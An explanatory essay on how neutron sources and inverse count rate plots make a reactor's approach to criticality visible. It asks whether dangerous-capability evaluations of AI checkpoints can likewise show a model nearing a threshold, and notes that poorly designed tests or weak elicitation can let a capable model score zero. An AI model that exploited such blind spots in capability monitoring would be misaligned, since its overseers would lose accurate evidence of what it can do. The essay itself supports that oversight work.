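# Neutron sources in reactor startup and warning signals in AI training runs: how far the comparison holds

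## Reactors, training runs and the question

A startup neutron source is a device or material that supplies a steady flow of neutrons to a shut-down nuclear reactor. Operators install one so that their detectors have neutrons to count while the core is still well short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can then track the core's approach to that point from the first movement of the controls, while the reactor's power is still negligible. Companies that train the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, also have a process to monitor. A model gains abilities during training, some of which could help people do severe harm, and the developer tests the model to find out which abilities it has. Whether the reactor practice carries over to that testing depends on how both work.

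### Fission and the multiplication factor

Most power reactors run on uranium, and the isotope uranium-235 is their principal fuel. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Fission releases new neutrons and energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Bernard's *Subcritical Multiplication and Reactor Startup*, lecture notes from the MIT Nuclear Reactor Laboratory, gives the average as two and a half new neutrons per fission. These can split more nuclei, which release neutrons in turn, creating a chain reaction.

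Many neutrons never cause another fission. They leave the split nucleus at high speed, and uranium-235 absorbs fast neutrons poorly, so most reactors surround the fuel with a moderator, commonly water, that slows them through collisions. Some leak out of the core before they have slowed. The water and steel absorb others, as does uranium-238, the far more common isotope, which mostly absorbs them without splitting. The chain reaction can still sustain itself if these losses are small enough. Each fission releases an average of two and a half neutrons, so the reaction continues at a constant rate if one and a half are lost and one causes another fission.

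Physicists express this balance as the multiplication factor, or k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the previous generation. If k is below 1, the reactor is subcritical and the chain reaction dies out. If k equals 1, the reactor is critical and the reaction sustains itself. If k is above 1, the reactor is supercritical and the reaction grows. The *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses for training, gives the example of a core with k at 0.9 and no neutron source that starts with 1,000 neutrons. The next generation has 900, the one after it 810, then 729, and eventually there are none.

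Operators change k mainly with control rods, which contain a material such as boron that absorbs neutrons readily. A rod inside the core absorbs neutrons that might otherwise cause fission, so pushing it in lowers k and pulling it out raises k. In some reactors, operators can also adjust the amount of absorber dissolved in the cooling water. A startup begins with k well below 1, and operators raise it in steps.

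Operators infer k from neutron detectors in or around the core, because no gauge displays it directly. A detector produces an electrical pulse when it registers a neutron, and the number of neutrons it registers per second is its count rate. With a source in place, the count rate climbs as the rods come out, even though the reaction cannot yet sustain itself. Operators can use a known formula to work out from this climb how close k is to 1.

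### Critical at a few watts

A reactor is "critical" when it is in balance, which can happen at almost any power level. The word does not suggest an emergency, as it does in everyday English. Bernard notes that reactors may be critical at a few watts or less, which is too little to warm the core noticeably. A change in power changes the temperature only above a level that engineers call the point of adding heat.

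A reactor can be critical while producing far too little power to be useful. Operators bring the reactor critical in the source range, the lowest of the three ranges in the NRC manual, which runs from a hundred-millionth of one percent of full power to a ten-thousandth of one percent. For a large plant rated at 3,000 megawatts of heat, that would be from about 0.3 watts to 3 kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle draws. To raise the power, the operators hold k slightly above 1 and let the neutron population grow. As the fuel and water warm up, k falls again, which helps to steady the reactor at the new level. In the boiling-water plants that the manual covers, the main rise in electrical output comes only between about 25 and 100 percent of full power.

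Reaching criticality does no damage, and no reactor can run without it. The danger is passing it unnoticed and continuing to raise k. A brand-new core, or one that has been shut down for many months, can hold so few neutrons that the detectors register almost nothing, so an operator withdrawing rods would see no change on the instruments. The NRC warns that by the time the power was high enough to show, it could be rising fast enough to cause an accident.

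To guard against this, operators do not begin the approach to criticality unless their instruments already give a usable reading. The instruments must be "on scale", meaning that the reading is between the instrument's minimum and maximum, so that a change in the core changes the reading. Bernard teaches students that otherwise the operator cannot tell whether an action is having the intended effect.

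Plants express the rule as a minimum count rate. The technical specifications of one American plant, on file with the NRC, require staff to verify at least three counts per second before they withdraw a control rod, though they allow a lower rate if the signal is clear enough above the noise. Other licensing papers held by the NRC give two reasons for the figure. It provides assurance that the detectors are monitoring the core, and it keeps the starting neutron level above the minimum that engineers assumed when they analysed the sudden drop of a control rod out of the core. Some reactors enforce the rule with an interlock, a device that physically or electrically blocks an action until a condition is met. Manuals from the University of Texas's Nuclear Engineering Teaching Laboratory (NETL) describe an interlock on a research reactor that prevents the rods from moving if the minimum source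 level is absent.

The rule requires evidence that the instruments can detect neutrons from the core. When a detector reads zero, the most likely explanation in most shut-down reactors is that the core is far from critical. But the rule forbids operators from acting on that explanation, because a detector that couldn't pick up the core's neutrons would also read zero.

### Training runs and checkpoints

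The AI models discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the process that sets the weights, and it has two main parts.

The first is pretraining. The weights start out more or less random. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The software repeats this over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips, typically for weeks or months. Predicting text well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, which the model learns in the process.

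Further training, or post-training, turns the predictor into something people can use. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers, and on practice problems that a computer can mark, such as programming exercises. The model learns to follow instructions and use tools such as a web browser. Developers also train it to refuse harmful requests. Post-training can add a lot of ability, so what the finished model can do is not fixed when pretraining ends.

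Developers choose the data, the size of the network, the amount of computation and the practice tasks, but they don't write in the model's abilities directly. They can forecast, sometimes accurately, how far the average prediction error will fall. But there is no setting for skill at chemistry or at breaking into computers, so developers must test a model to find out how much of either it has acquired.

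They can do so before the run is over, because they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. Engineers save them partly to avoid losing weeks of work to a hardware failure, but each checkpoint is also a working model that a tester can examine while the run continues. Companies already include checkpoints in safety assessments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its AI, provides for assessing various checkpoints before and after release. It counts different checkpoints as the same model if their basic abilities stem mainly from the same original training run.

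### Evaluations and capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's process in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Staff first identify plausible ways someone could use a model to do great damage, and the abilities the model would need. They then build a set of tasks that stand in for those abilities and see whether they can get the model to score highly. For example, an evaluation for cyberattacks might place the model in a practice network containing a protected file and record how far it gets.

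Such a test measures what the model can do. Separate tests cover whether it would do so unprompted and whether its safeguards would stop a malicious user. This makes elicitation important, which is the effort to get a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails a task when simply asked may succeed with better instructions, more computing time or software that lets it work in many small steps, and a malicious outsider might supply all of these.

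A score can be compared with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are needed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). This means that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. While still weighing the newer evidence, OpenAI explained that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at the lower level, "High".

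Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the two levels, a model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. At the Critical level, safeguards are also required during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model, so testing for that level only at the end of development would be too late.

OpenAI describes its threshold in words, and other companies mostly do the same, but an evaluation yields a score. Someone therefore has to decide which score on which tasks corresponds to the description. Shah and colleagues make this an explicit step by defining the threshold and then mapping it to a measurable result. Because safeguards can take time to build, the developer also needs to forecast when a model will reach the threshold.

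### The question

Could a developer be required to show that its tests would register a dangerous capability before the model has it?

A test would "register" it beforehand if its result began to change while the model was still below the threshold, early enough for somebody to act. The requirement could come from a law, a regulator or the company's own policy. In each case it would apply to the tests before the model, as the reactor rule applies first to the detectors.

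In this comparison, further training corresponds to withdrawing the control rods, since both drive the system forward. The evaluation corresponds to the detector, and the capability threshold to criticality. These pairings are an analytical device and come from none of the works named above. They are also incomplete, because nothing in the account of training so far corresponds to the neutron source, which gives the detector a measurable reading before there is any danger.

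The question matters in practice because developers rely on low scores. Shah and colleagues write that they would typically use these evaluations to argue that a model lacks the abilities needed for misuse, and so needs no special safeguards. That argument is sensible if the test is good. But if every task is as hard as the threshold itself, a model with no relevant ability would score zero, and so might one that was most of the way there. Poor elicitation can have the same effect at any level of difficulty. Like the operator with a silent detector, the developer then could not tell whether there was nothing to detect or the measurement had missed it.

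Some companies try to leave themselves a margin. Google, for example, sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main capability thresholds, to flag that a model may reach a main threshold before the next full assessment. An alert threshold sets the point on the scale at which the company reacts. A rule modelled on reactor startup would also require evidence that the reading responds to changes in capability at all in that part of the scale.

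## How a neutron source makes the approach visible

A reactor's detectors respond long before criticality because even a core that cannot sustain a chain reaction multiplies the neutrons it receives. Each neutron from the source can start a chain of fissions that runs for some generations before dying out. The closer k is to 1, the longer these chains last and the more neutrons they contain. This effect, which engineers call subcritical multiplication, raises the neutron level above what the source alone supplies.

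### From one generation to the next

Bernard's MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes explain the effect with a simple case. A source releases 100 neutrons in every generation into a core with k at 0.6. The first 100 produce 60 neutrons by fission in the next generation, and the source adds another 100, for a total of 160. Those 160 produce 96, and another 100 from the source bring the total to 196.

| Generation | Neutrons from fission | Neutrons from the source | Total |
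|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 196 |
| 3 | 118 | 100 | 218 |
| 4 | 131 | 100 | 231 |
| 5 | 139 | 100 | 239 |
| 6 | 144 | 100 | 244 |
| 7 | 147 | 100 | 247 |
| 8 | 149 | 100 | 249 |
| 9 | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| 10 | 150 | 100 | 250 |

The total settles at 250 because gains and losses then match. A population of 250 produces 150 neutrons by fission, the source supplies 100, and the next generation has 250 again. (Bernard rounds each batch to whole neutrons. Without rounding, the total would keep creeping towards 250 and never quite get there.)

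The general formula follows from adding up the batches. Let S be the number of neutrons that the source supplies per generation and N the total once it has settled. The newest batch contributes S neutrons. The batch before it has been through one generation of fission and contributes kS, the one before that k²S, and so on:

N = S(1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term:

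kN = S(k + k² + k³ + …)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves N − kN = S, and therefore

N = S / (1 − k)

This holds only while k is below 1. Otherwise the terms of the series do not shrink, and the sum has no limit.

The core's distance from criticality is 1 − k. In Bernard's example it is 0.4, which gives a neutron level of 100 / 0.4 = 250. If an operator halves the distance by raising k to 0.8, the level doubles to 500. Halving it again, with k at 0.9, gives 1,000. The same increase in k therefore adds more neutrons when the core is closer to criticality. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 83 neutrons, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 500. A Canadian training text on nuceng.ca (2004) compares the core to an amplifier whose gain is 1/(1 − k). The gain is 2.5 at k = 0.6 and about 71 at k = 0.986.

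The detectors register neutrons that leak out of the core, and the leakage is proportional to the level inside, so the count rate obeys the same law. That is convenient, because in most reactors nobody knows the true strength of the source. Dividing the formula for one moment by the formula for another makes S cancel:

(later count rate) / (earlier count rate) = (1 − earlier k) / (1 − later k)

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training handbook for staff at nuclear facilities, gives a worked example. A detector registers 42 counts per second in a core with k at 0.9901. The operator withdraws control rods until k is 0.9950, which cuts the distance to criticality from 0.0099 to 0.0050. The count rate rises to 83 per second, nearly double, after a change in k of about half a percent.

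### Plotting the inverse

A graph of the count rate itself against rod position would be awkward to use. The curve climbs gently, then ever more steeply, and according to the formula it grows without limit as k approaches 1. There is therefore no value of the multiplication at which the reactor clearly becomes critical, according to the U.S. Department of Energy handbook.

No particular count rate marks criticality either, since a stronger source produces a higher reading at the same k. According to operator-training slides, also on nuceng.ca (2004), the rise comes at very low power after a long shutdown and at higher power after a short one. An operator who had learned to expect criticality at a certain reading would be wrong once the source strength changed.

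The inverse is much easier to read. Rearranging the formula gives S/N = 1 − k, which falls to zero when the reactor becomes critical. Operators therefore divide the starting count rate by the current count rate and plot the result against whatever they are changing, which may be the rod position, the absorber concentration in the water or the amount of fuel in the core. This is called the inverse count rate plot, or 1/M plot, where M stands for multiplication. It starts at 1 and falls towards zero, and operators extend the line to estimate where it will reach zero.

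A strict version of the plot would use the true strength of the source instead of the starting count rate. Using the starting count rate changes the scale, so a value of 0.5 means that half of the starting distance remains, however large that distance was. The line still reaches zero at the same point, which is what the operator needs to know.

In the example that Bernard plots, the operator is raising a control blade, which is a flat control rod.

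| Blade height (inches) | Count rate, relative to the start | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 4.15 | 0.24 |

The first two-inch movement raises the count rate by 30 percent, and the third more than doubles it. The inverse count rate, in the last column, falls almost linearly, by 0.23, 0.26 and 0.27 over the same three movements. Extending the line to zero gives 8.0 inches, where Bernard predicts criticality. A further reading, about eight times the starting count rate, has an inverse of 0.125. A straight line from 1 at 0 inches to zero at 8 inches passes through that value at 7 inches.

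### The startup procedure

Operators draw the plot during startup, adding one point at a time. Before they begin, they independently predict where the rods should be when the reactor becomes critical, based on the time since shutdown, the temperature and the state of the fuel. If the actual position is far from this estimate, the core is not behaving as its designers intended.

Before moving the rods, the operators record the reference count rate. They withdraw the rods a little, stop, and wait for the count rate to settle. Then they record the new count rate, divide the reference by it, mark the point on the graph and extend the line to zero. This gives a new estimate of how much further the rods can go. The operators use it to choose the size of the next step, then repeat the process.

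The U.S. Department of Energy handbook includes a set of readings for trainees to plot. The last column of this table adds the prediction an operator would get at each stage by drawing a line through the two latest points.

| Rod withdrawal (inches) | Counts per second | Inverse | Predicted critical position (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
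| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The handbook gives the critical rod position as about 13 inches. Every prediction from the second step on is close to that, even though the count has risen by only a third at 4 inches. The first prediction is far too high, which is dangerous. An operator who believed it and pulled the rods straight out to 15 inches would have gone past criticality while expecting another 7 inches of travel.

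The bad start probably happened because a control rod's effect varies along its length. According to the handbook, each inch of rod movement changes k least near the top and bottom of the core and most in the middle. Here the first two inches lowered the inverse by 0.09, and each of the next few steps lowered it by about 0.16. Bernard warns that real plots are usually not straight, and names instrument noise and badly placed sources and detectors as causes. So operators keep the steps small and redraw the line after each one.

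Predicting criticality requires a formula as well as a signal. The source ensures there are neutrons to count, but a rising count alone shows only that the core is getting closer to criticality. Operators can tell how much closer because they know how the count relates to k and that every core becomes critical at k = 1. A developer who watches a test score rise during training has a similar signal. Whether AI has an equivalent formula and a known threshold is a separate question, which the nuclear texts do not discuss.

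### Why the count takes longer to settle

The formula gives the level the neutron population eventually reaches. The time it takes to get there depends on how long each batch of source neutrons keeps producing descendants. With k at 0.6, a batch of 100 shrinks to 60, 36, 22 and so on, with only one left after nine generations. With k at 0.99, the same batch still has about 90 descendants after ten generations. The total cannot level off while old batches are still adding to it, so the count keeps rising after the rods have stopped.

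An online reference page, *Subcritical Multiplication*, estimates the settling time from the number of generations a batch of neutrons takes to fall to a hundredth of its original size, which is ln(0.01)/ln(k). This is 9 generations when k is 0.6, about 460 when k is 0.99, and about 4,600 when k is 0.999. Each tenfold reduction in the gap between k and 1 makes the wait roughly ten times longer.

Converting generations to seconds requires the average time between them, which Bernard calculates to be about 0.08 seconds for a typical core that uses ordinary water. Almost all of that time is due to the small share of neutrons that arrive late. At 0.08 seconds per generation, the count would settle in under a second at k = 0.6, in a little over half a minute at 0.99, and in about six minutes at 0.999. These figures are rough, but they fit the experience reported in the U.S. Department of Energy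 handbook, where the neutron population typically settles within one to two minutes and takes longer when the reactor is closer to critical.

At k = 1, the neutron count climbs steadily instead of settling, even when the control rods are stationary. Each generation fully replaces itself, and the source adds another S neutrons.

A reading taken while the count is still rising is always too low, and a low count makes the core look further from criticality than it is. Suppose that in the handbook's example the operator stopped at 10 inches and took the reading when the count had reached 160 per second on its way to 192. The inverse would be 0.31 instead of 0.26, and the line through the last two points would reach zero at 16 inches instead of the true figure of about 13. The error becomes more likely as the startup goes on, because a wait that was long enough for the early steps becomes too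 short. This is one of Bernard's reasons for insisting that a startup be slow.

### A source is not a starter

A startup source makes it safer to start a reactor, but the chain reaction can begin without one. The name suggests something like a car's starter motor, without which the engine would stay still, and some descriptions encourage that idea. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, calls a new reactor "completely dormant" without active neutrons to strike its fuel. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which makes material for startup sources, correctly explains that fresh fuel has too few neutrons to "safely initiate a chain reaction", but a reader who skips the word "safely" will think the reaction cannot start without a source.

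The source does not affect k. Bernard writes k as the product of six factors, and the strength of the source is not one of them. The factors follow a neutron through its life, and include its chance of staying in the core while it slows down, its chance of escaping capture by uranium-238, and the number of new neutrons that result when the fuel absorbs it. Operators change one of the six when they move the rods or adjust the absorber in the water, changes in water temperature affect the leakage, and the fuel determines the rest. Doubling the source doubles the count rate at every rod position but does not change the critical position.

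Even a core without an installed source has neutrons, because uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), from the first volume of the same handbook, gives the yield of uranium-238 as almost 60 neutrons per hour per gram, or about 17,000 per second per tonne. The core of a large power reactor holds tens of tonnes. These neutrons are more than enough to start a chain reaction once k allows one, even if the detectors register almost none of them.

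Suppose the core's own neutrons give a detector one count every 100 seconds when k is 0.9. For the count rate to reach one per second, the neutron level must rise a hundredfold, so the distance to criticality must shrink from 0.1 to 0.001, where k is 0.999. The operator would cover 99 percent of the remaining distance with almost no counts to go by, and could easily withdraw the rods past the critical point before the count rate became useful. Adding a source a thousand times stronger than the core's own supply does not change the rod position at which the reactor becomes critical, but it raises the count rate to ten per second at k = 0.9 and twenty at 0.95, so the operator can plot the whole approach.

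Operators can also start some reactors safely without an installed source. The U.S. Department of Energy handbook describes limiting how fast they withdraw the rods, or making them wait between steps, so that the neutrons already present have time to multiply. Waiting lets the count reach its settled level but cannot raise that level, which depends on the supply of neutrons. The method therefore suits cores that produce enough neutrons of their own to bring the detectors into range before criticality.

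### Primary and secondary sources

A core that has been running recently often has plenty of neutrons of its own. Its fission products give off gamma rays, which can knock neutrons out of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in small amounts in ordinary water. This supply fades as the fission products decay. According to Bernard, the useful ones last two to three months. New cores, and old ones after a long shutdown, need an installed source.

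Primary sources emit neutrons from the day they are made, so they can be used in a core that has never run. A common one is californium-252, an artificial isotope whose nuclei split spontaneously at a high rate. Oak Ridge National Laboratory makes it by bombarding curium with neutrons in a research reactor, and supplied a batch for the startup of the two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. Another type mixes beryllium with a substance such as plutonium that emits alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of the beryllium nuclei.

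Secondary sources emit no neutrons when they are first put into the core. *Secondary Sources*, a product description from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, covers rods filled with pellets of antimony and beryllium, neither of which is radioactive at that point. While the reactor runs, neutrons turn some of the antimony into radioactive antimony-124. Its gamma rays release neutrons from the beryllium, and these are available for the next startup.

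A secondary source weakens during a shutdown because antimony-124 has a half-life of 60.2 days. About 70 percent of it remains after 30 days, 25 percent after 120 days and less than 2 percent after a year. In *Secondary source reconfiguration for a Westinghouse four-loop plant*, Amiri and Chen calculated the effect on detector readings at a plant that was considering using fewer source rods in a new position. They predicted a count rate 2.8 times as high after a 30-day shutdown as after a 120-day one, almost exactly the ratio the half-life implies. They compared four arrangements, with two or four rods per fuel assembly in either of two positions. All four gave both detectors an adequate signal after 30 days, but after 120 days only the arrangement with four rods per assembly in the better position did.

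The count rate in these calculations fell because S had fallen, but a fall in k would also lower it. An operator who sees only the detector cannot tell whether a weak reading comes from an old source or from a core that is far from critical.

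## When the count rate can be trusted

A low count rate can come from an old source, a core far from criticality, or a faulty or badly placed detector. A reading that looks normal can also be misleading. Operators can judge from the count rate how close a core is to criticality only if the source supplies enough neutrons, the detector works and sits where its count depends on the core and not mainly on the source, and the count is high enough for a real change to stand out from chance variation. Checking for a minimum count rate before startup tests some of these conditions much better than others.

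### Enough neutrons from the source

A "blind start-up" is one in which operators withdraw control rods without an accurate measurement of how the neutron level is changing. Gordon, Williams and colleagues explain in *Itô-calculus based mathematical models for stochastic nuclear reactor kinetics and dynamics simulations* (2024) that this can happen with a new core or after a long shutdown. The operators must then withdraw the rods gradually until the neutron level is high enough to measure accurately. Operators avoid blind start-ups whenever they can, but neutron sources are expensive and expose construction workers to radiation, so designers have a reason to install as little source material as possible.

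Minimum count rates limit how far they can go. Boiling-water plants in the United States commonly use a minimum of three counts per second. For American-designed pressurized-water reactors, whose startup detectors stand outside the core, Amiri and Chen report minimums of 2, 0.5 or 0.2 counts per second, depending on the plant and the type of detector. These minimums apply while staff load the fuel, to show that the detectors work. Staff first load the two assemblies that contain source rods, so that the detectors have neutrons to count. The plant in Amiri and Chen's study has a minimum of 0.2, and its detectors read down to 0.1. The minimum therefore depends more on the detector than on the core, and does not correspond to any particular value of k.

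### A detector that works

Amiri and Chen calculated that two detectors of the same model should both have started at about 10 counts per second as staff loaded the first fuel assemblies, but one read 3.1 and the other 7.7. They say such differences are not unusual. The weaker detector's starting count also varied between 2.8 and 5.6 over seven fuel cycles, with a standard deviation of 22.9 percent. The loading pattern was the same each time, so they attribute the variation to the detector rather than to the number of neutrons reaching it.

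They corrected for this using each detector's record. For the weaker one, they multiplied the calculated count by 0.31 to match its past performance, by 0.77 for the variation between cycles, and by 0.75 for other uncertainties, a figure they admit has no formal basis. A calculated 10 counts per second becomes a predicted 1.8. A constant error does little harm during the startup, because operators divide one reading by another from the same detector and the error cancels. It matters more for the minimum count rate, which is an absolute number.

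Electrical noise can make a count too high. *Use of Fission Chambers for Monitoring Neutron Flux for the First Start-ups* (Olive, Luth and colleagues, 2016) describes the restart of two refurbished reactors at the Bruce A power station in Canada. The temporary detectors averaged 4 counts per minute with the fuel loaded, though staff had predicted about 20. The detectors were less sensitive than the maker's information sheet indicated, and staff had set the electronics to reject small pulses, which also removed some genuine counts. Welding, nearby radio transmissions and an overhead crane all produced false pulses. At 4 real counts per minute, a short burst of noise can look like a sharp rise in the neutron level.

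A minimum count rate therefore means little unless plant staff also measure the noise. Constellation, which operates the FitzPatrick boiling-water plant, asked the NRC in its *License Amendment Request* (2023) to accept either the existing minimum of 3 counts per second, with a signal at least twice as strong as the noise, or a minimum of 0.7 counts per second, with a signal at least 20 times as strong. A General Electric study had found that both standards give 95 percent confidence that the indicated signal is correct. Plant staff check the signal-to-noise ratio by comparing readings with the detector inserted and withdrawn. The NRC had already approved the second standard for other plants in 1992 and 2000.

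The count rate must also be below the highest rate the instrument can measure. On 15 October 1958, a failure at the top of the scale misled experimenters at the Boris Kidrič Institute in Vinča, Yugoslavia. Their research assembly consisted of natural uranium rods in a tank of heavy water, and they raised k by raising the water level. To expose metal foils to as many neutrons as possible while keeping the assembly subcritical, they raised the water in steps and watched three detectors.

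After the last step, two detectors rose and levelled off as they had before. The third behaved erratically, so the experimenters disconnected it. Five to eight minutes later, one of them smelled ozone and realised that the assembly was supercritical. They stopped the reaction with cadmium safety rods. Nobody had connected the rods to the neutron recorder so that they would drop automatically. Investigators later found that the two trusted detectors had saturated and were showing a constant maximum while the power kept rising. All six people present received large radiation doses, and one died.

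A subcritical core's count also levels off after each step, so the experimenters saw the pattern they expected even though the detectors were saturated. Requiring a minimum count rate would not have helped, since both readings were far above any minimum.

### A detector that responds to the core

A working detector can still fail to register what is happening in the core. At Bruce A, staff expected the nearest detector to respond as soon as they put fuel into the first channel, but it did not. They loaded the remaining five channels of that stage, then decided to continue and stop partway through the next stage to check the detector's position. It was about 30 centimetres out of place. According to Olive and colleagues, the staff continued because six channels could not hold enough fuel to become critical and the detectors were registering some neutrons. The water also contained gadolinium,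 a strong neutron absorber. The staff relied mainly on what they knew about the fuel, because the detector nearest to it had given them almost no information.

In a large core, a detector can also barely respond to fuel loaded far from it. At the plant that Amiri and Chen studied, one detector's reading stayed between 3.1 and 3.4 counts per second while staff loaded eight more assemblies, because none of the assemblies was near the detector.

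A detector too close to the source has the opposite problem. It counts plenty of neutrons, but few of them have been through the core. *MSRE Neutron Source Requirements* (Engel, Haubenreich and Prince, 1964) analysed this problem for the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, a research reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose uranium fuel was dissolved in hot liquid salt. The source would stand outside the reactor vessel, in the water-filled shield. Detectors could go into either of two vertical tubes, 120 and 150 degrees around the reactor from the source, or into a sloping instrument shaft on the opposite side.

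They calculated the neutron level at each position with the core empty, and again with about three quarters of the uranium needed for criticality, when k would be 0.91. The second and third columns below give their results, in neutrons crossing each square centimetre per million emitted by the source. The last two columns follow from those figures. The final column gives the amount of uranium at which a straight line through the two points on an inverse count rate plot would predict criticality, as a multiple of the amount actually needed.

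| Detector position | Core empty | k = 0.91 | Rise | Predicted critical amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120° from the source | 13 | 18 | 1.4 times | 2.7 |
| 150° from the source | 4 | 9 | 2.3 times | 1.4 |
| Instrument shaft, opposite the source | 2 | 7 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |

The level should rise elevenfold according to the formula S/(1 − k). It rises much less at every detector position, because most of the source's neutrons never enter the core. Many travel around it, through the gap between the reactor vessel and the shield, and reach the detectors regardless of the state of the fuel. At 120 degrees, these stray neutrons almost hide the core's contribution. An operator relying on that detector alone would overestimate the uranium the core needed by a factor of 2.7, and might add far too much at the next step.

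The core's share grows as k approaches 1 and eventually dominates everywhere, though later at some positions than at others. With the approximate formula that Engel and colleagues fitted to their results, the reading doubles by the time k reaches about 0.83 in the instrument shaft, but not until about 0.96 at 120 degrees. They recommended the shaft for the approach to criticality because the inverse count rate plot was straightest there.

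In the empty core, the worst detector position also has the highest reading, more than six times that in the shaft. A rule that requires only a minimum count is therefore easiest to satisfy where the detector reveals least about the core. An AI rule that required only a score above zero could have the same weakness. A model might score points for following instructions or for general knowledge, and so pass with a score that depends little on the dangerous capability. This parallel does not come from any of the nuclear works.

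### Chance variation in the count

Neutrons reach a detector at irregular intervals, so two counts taken under identical conditions will usually differ. If a detector registers N neutrons on average in a given time, the typical variation is about the square root of N. Ten seconds at 3 counts per second gives about 30 counts, give or take 5 or 6, which is 18 percent. At 0.3 counts per second, the same ten seconds gives 3 counts, with a variation of nearly 60 percent. (The true variation is somewhat larger, because neutrons from the same fission chain tend to arrive together.)

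An early rod movement may raise the count rate by only 10 percent. To see such a change clearly, an operator needs perhaps 1,000 counts, for which the typical variation is 3 percent. Collecting them takes under six minutes at 3 counts per second, nearly an hour at 0.3, and more than four hours at the 4 counts per minute of Bruce A. The operator can wait that long as long as the rods stay still and the core does not change during the count.

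A second problem arises when the core contains very few neutrons, and waiting does not solve it. Even in a supercritical core, a single neutron may leak out or be absorbed before it causes a fission, and many chains die out after a few generations. A strong source starts so many overlapping chains that the total number of neutrons stays close to the average. With a very weak source, the core can become supercritical and still contain almost no neutrons until one chain happens to keep growing.

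If the rods are still moving out, the delay is dangerous. The later the chain takes hold, the further k has risen above 1 and the faster the power then grows, so automatic systems that act at a set power level have less time to stop it. *Reactor Startup with Statistical Fluctuations*, a report from General Electric's research laboratory, explains that early chance differences persist after the power is high because they determine the conditions from which the later rise begins. It also states that the problem is limited, because in almost all practical cases the period in which chance matters ends before the core is far above critical.

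Hurwitz, MacMillan and colleagues (1963), in *Kinetics of Low Source Reactor Startups. Part I*, calculated how likely the power was to be at each level during a startup, for many combinations of source strength and rate of increase in k. Their model ignored the very short lifetime of a neutron and treated all the late-arriving neutrons from fission as one group. They compared the results with measurements from Godiva, an experimental reactor run with a weak source, and suggested how to adjust the model so that its errors would be on the safe side.

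Engineers still use this approach to decide how weak a source can be. Williams (2019) describes the aim as finding a source strength that makes a "rogue transient", an unexpected surge of power, sufficiently unlikely. In Gordon and colleagues' procedure, the engineer first picks an acceptable probability, usually between one in 100 million and one in 100,000, and then finds the neutron level that the real level has only that probability of falling below. Suppose the average is 10,000 neutrons and this low level is 500, a twentieth as many. The engineer then runs an ordinary startup calculation, which ignores random variation, for a source a twentieth as strong as the real one. If power, temperature and pressure stay within their limits, the startup is acceptable.

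That procedure calculates the probabilities without including the effect of rising temperature on k. Gordon and colleagues tested this simplification with a different mathematical method, which they had first compared with repeated startups of the Caliban research reactor. Their results suggest that it does not affect the safety probabilities.

### Accident limits and monitoring at Oak Ridge

Engel and colleagues gave two separate reasons why the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment needed a source. The first was to limit an accident. If k rose suddenly, the core had to contain enough neutrons for the power to reach the level that triggered the safety system before k went too high. The second was to monitor the chain reaction, which required enough neutrons at the detectors. A single source can serve both purposes, but the amounts needed are very different.

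The fuel itself met the first need. Uranium gives off alpha particles, and in this salt some of them knocked neutrons out of beryllium and fluorine. Engel and colleagues estimated that the fuel supplied about 400,000 neutrons per second once the core held enough uranium to become critical. That was enough to make chance variation unimportant, and they calculated that even the worst credible withdrawal of the control rods would then do no damage, provided the safety system worked. They concluded that safety required no added source. Nor did it require instruments able to detect the fuel's neutrons, because the supply was certain to be there.

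The same neutrons were far too few for monitoring. To shut this reactor down completely, operators would drain the salt into a tank. To restart it, they would use helium pressure to push the salt back into the core, with the rods set so that k would reach about 0.98 when the core was full. They would then withdraw the rods further to make the reactor critical. Interlocks required at least 2 counts per second before the rods moved in preparation for filling, before helium entered the tank, and before the final withdrawal.

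With the core full and the rods in, the fuel needed to supply about 40 million neutrons per second to satisfy the last interlock, but it supplied only a hundredth of that. The standard detector would have registered roughly one of the fuel's neutrons every 50 seconds. After a few days at full power, the fission products would release enough neutrons to satisfy the interlock and would continue to do so for several weeks. For other startups, the reactor needed an external source of at least 7 million neutrons per second.

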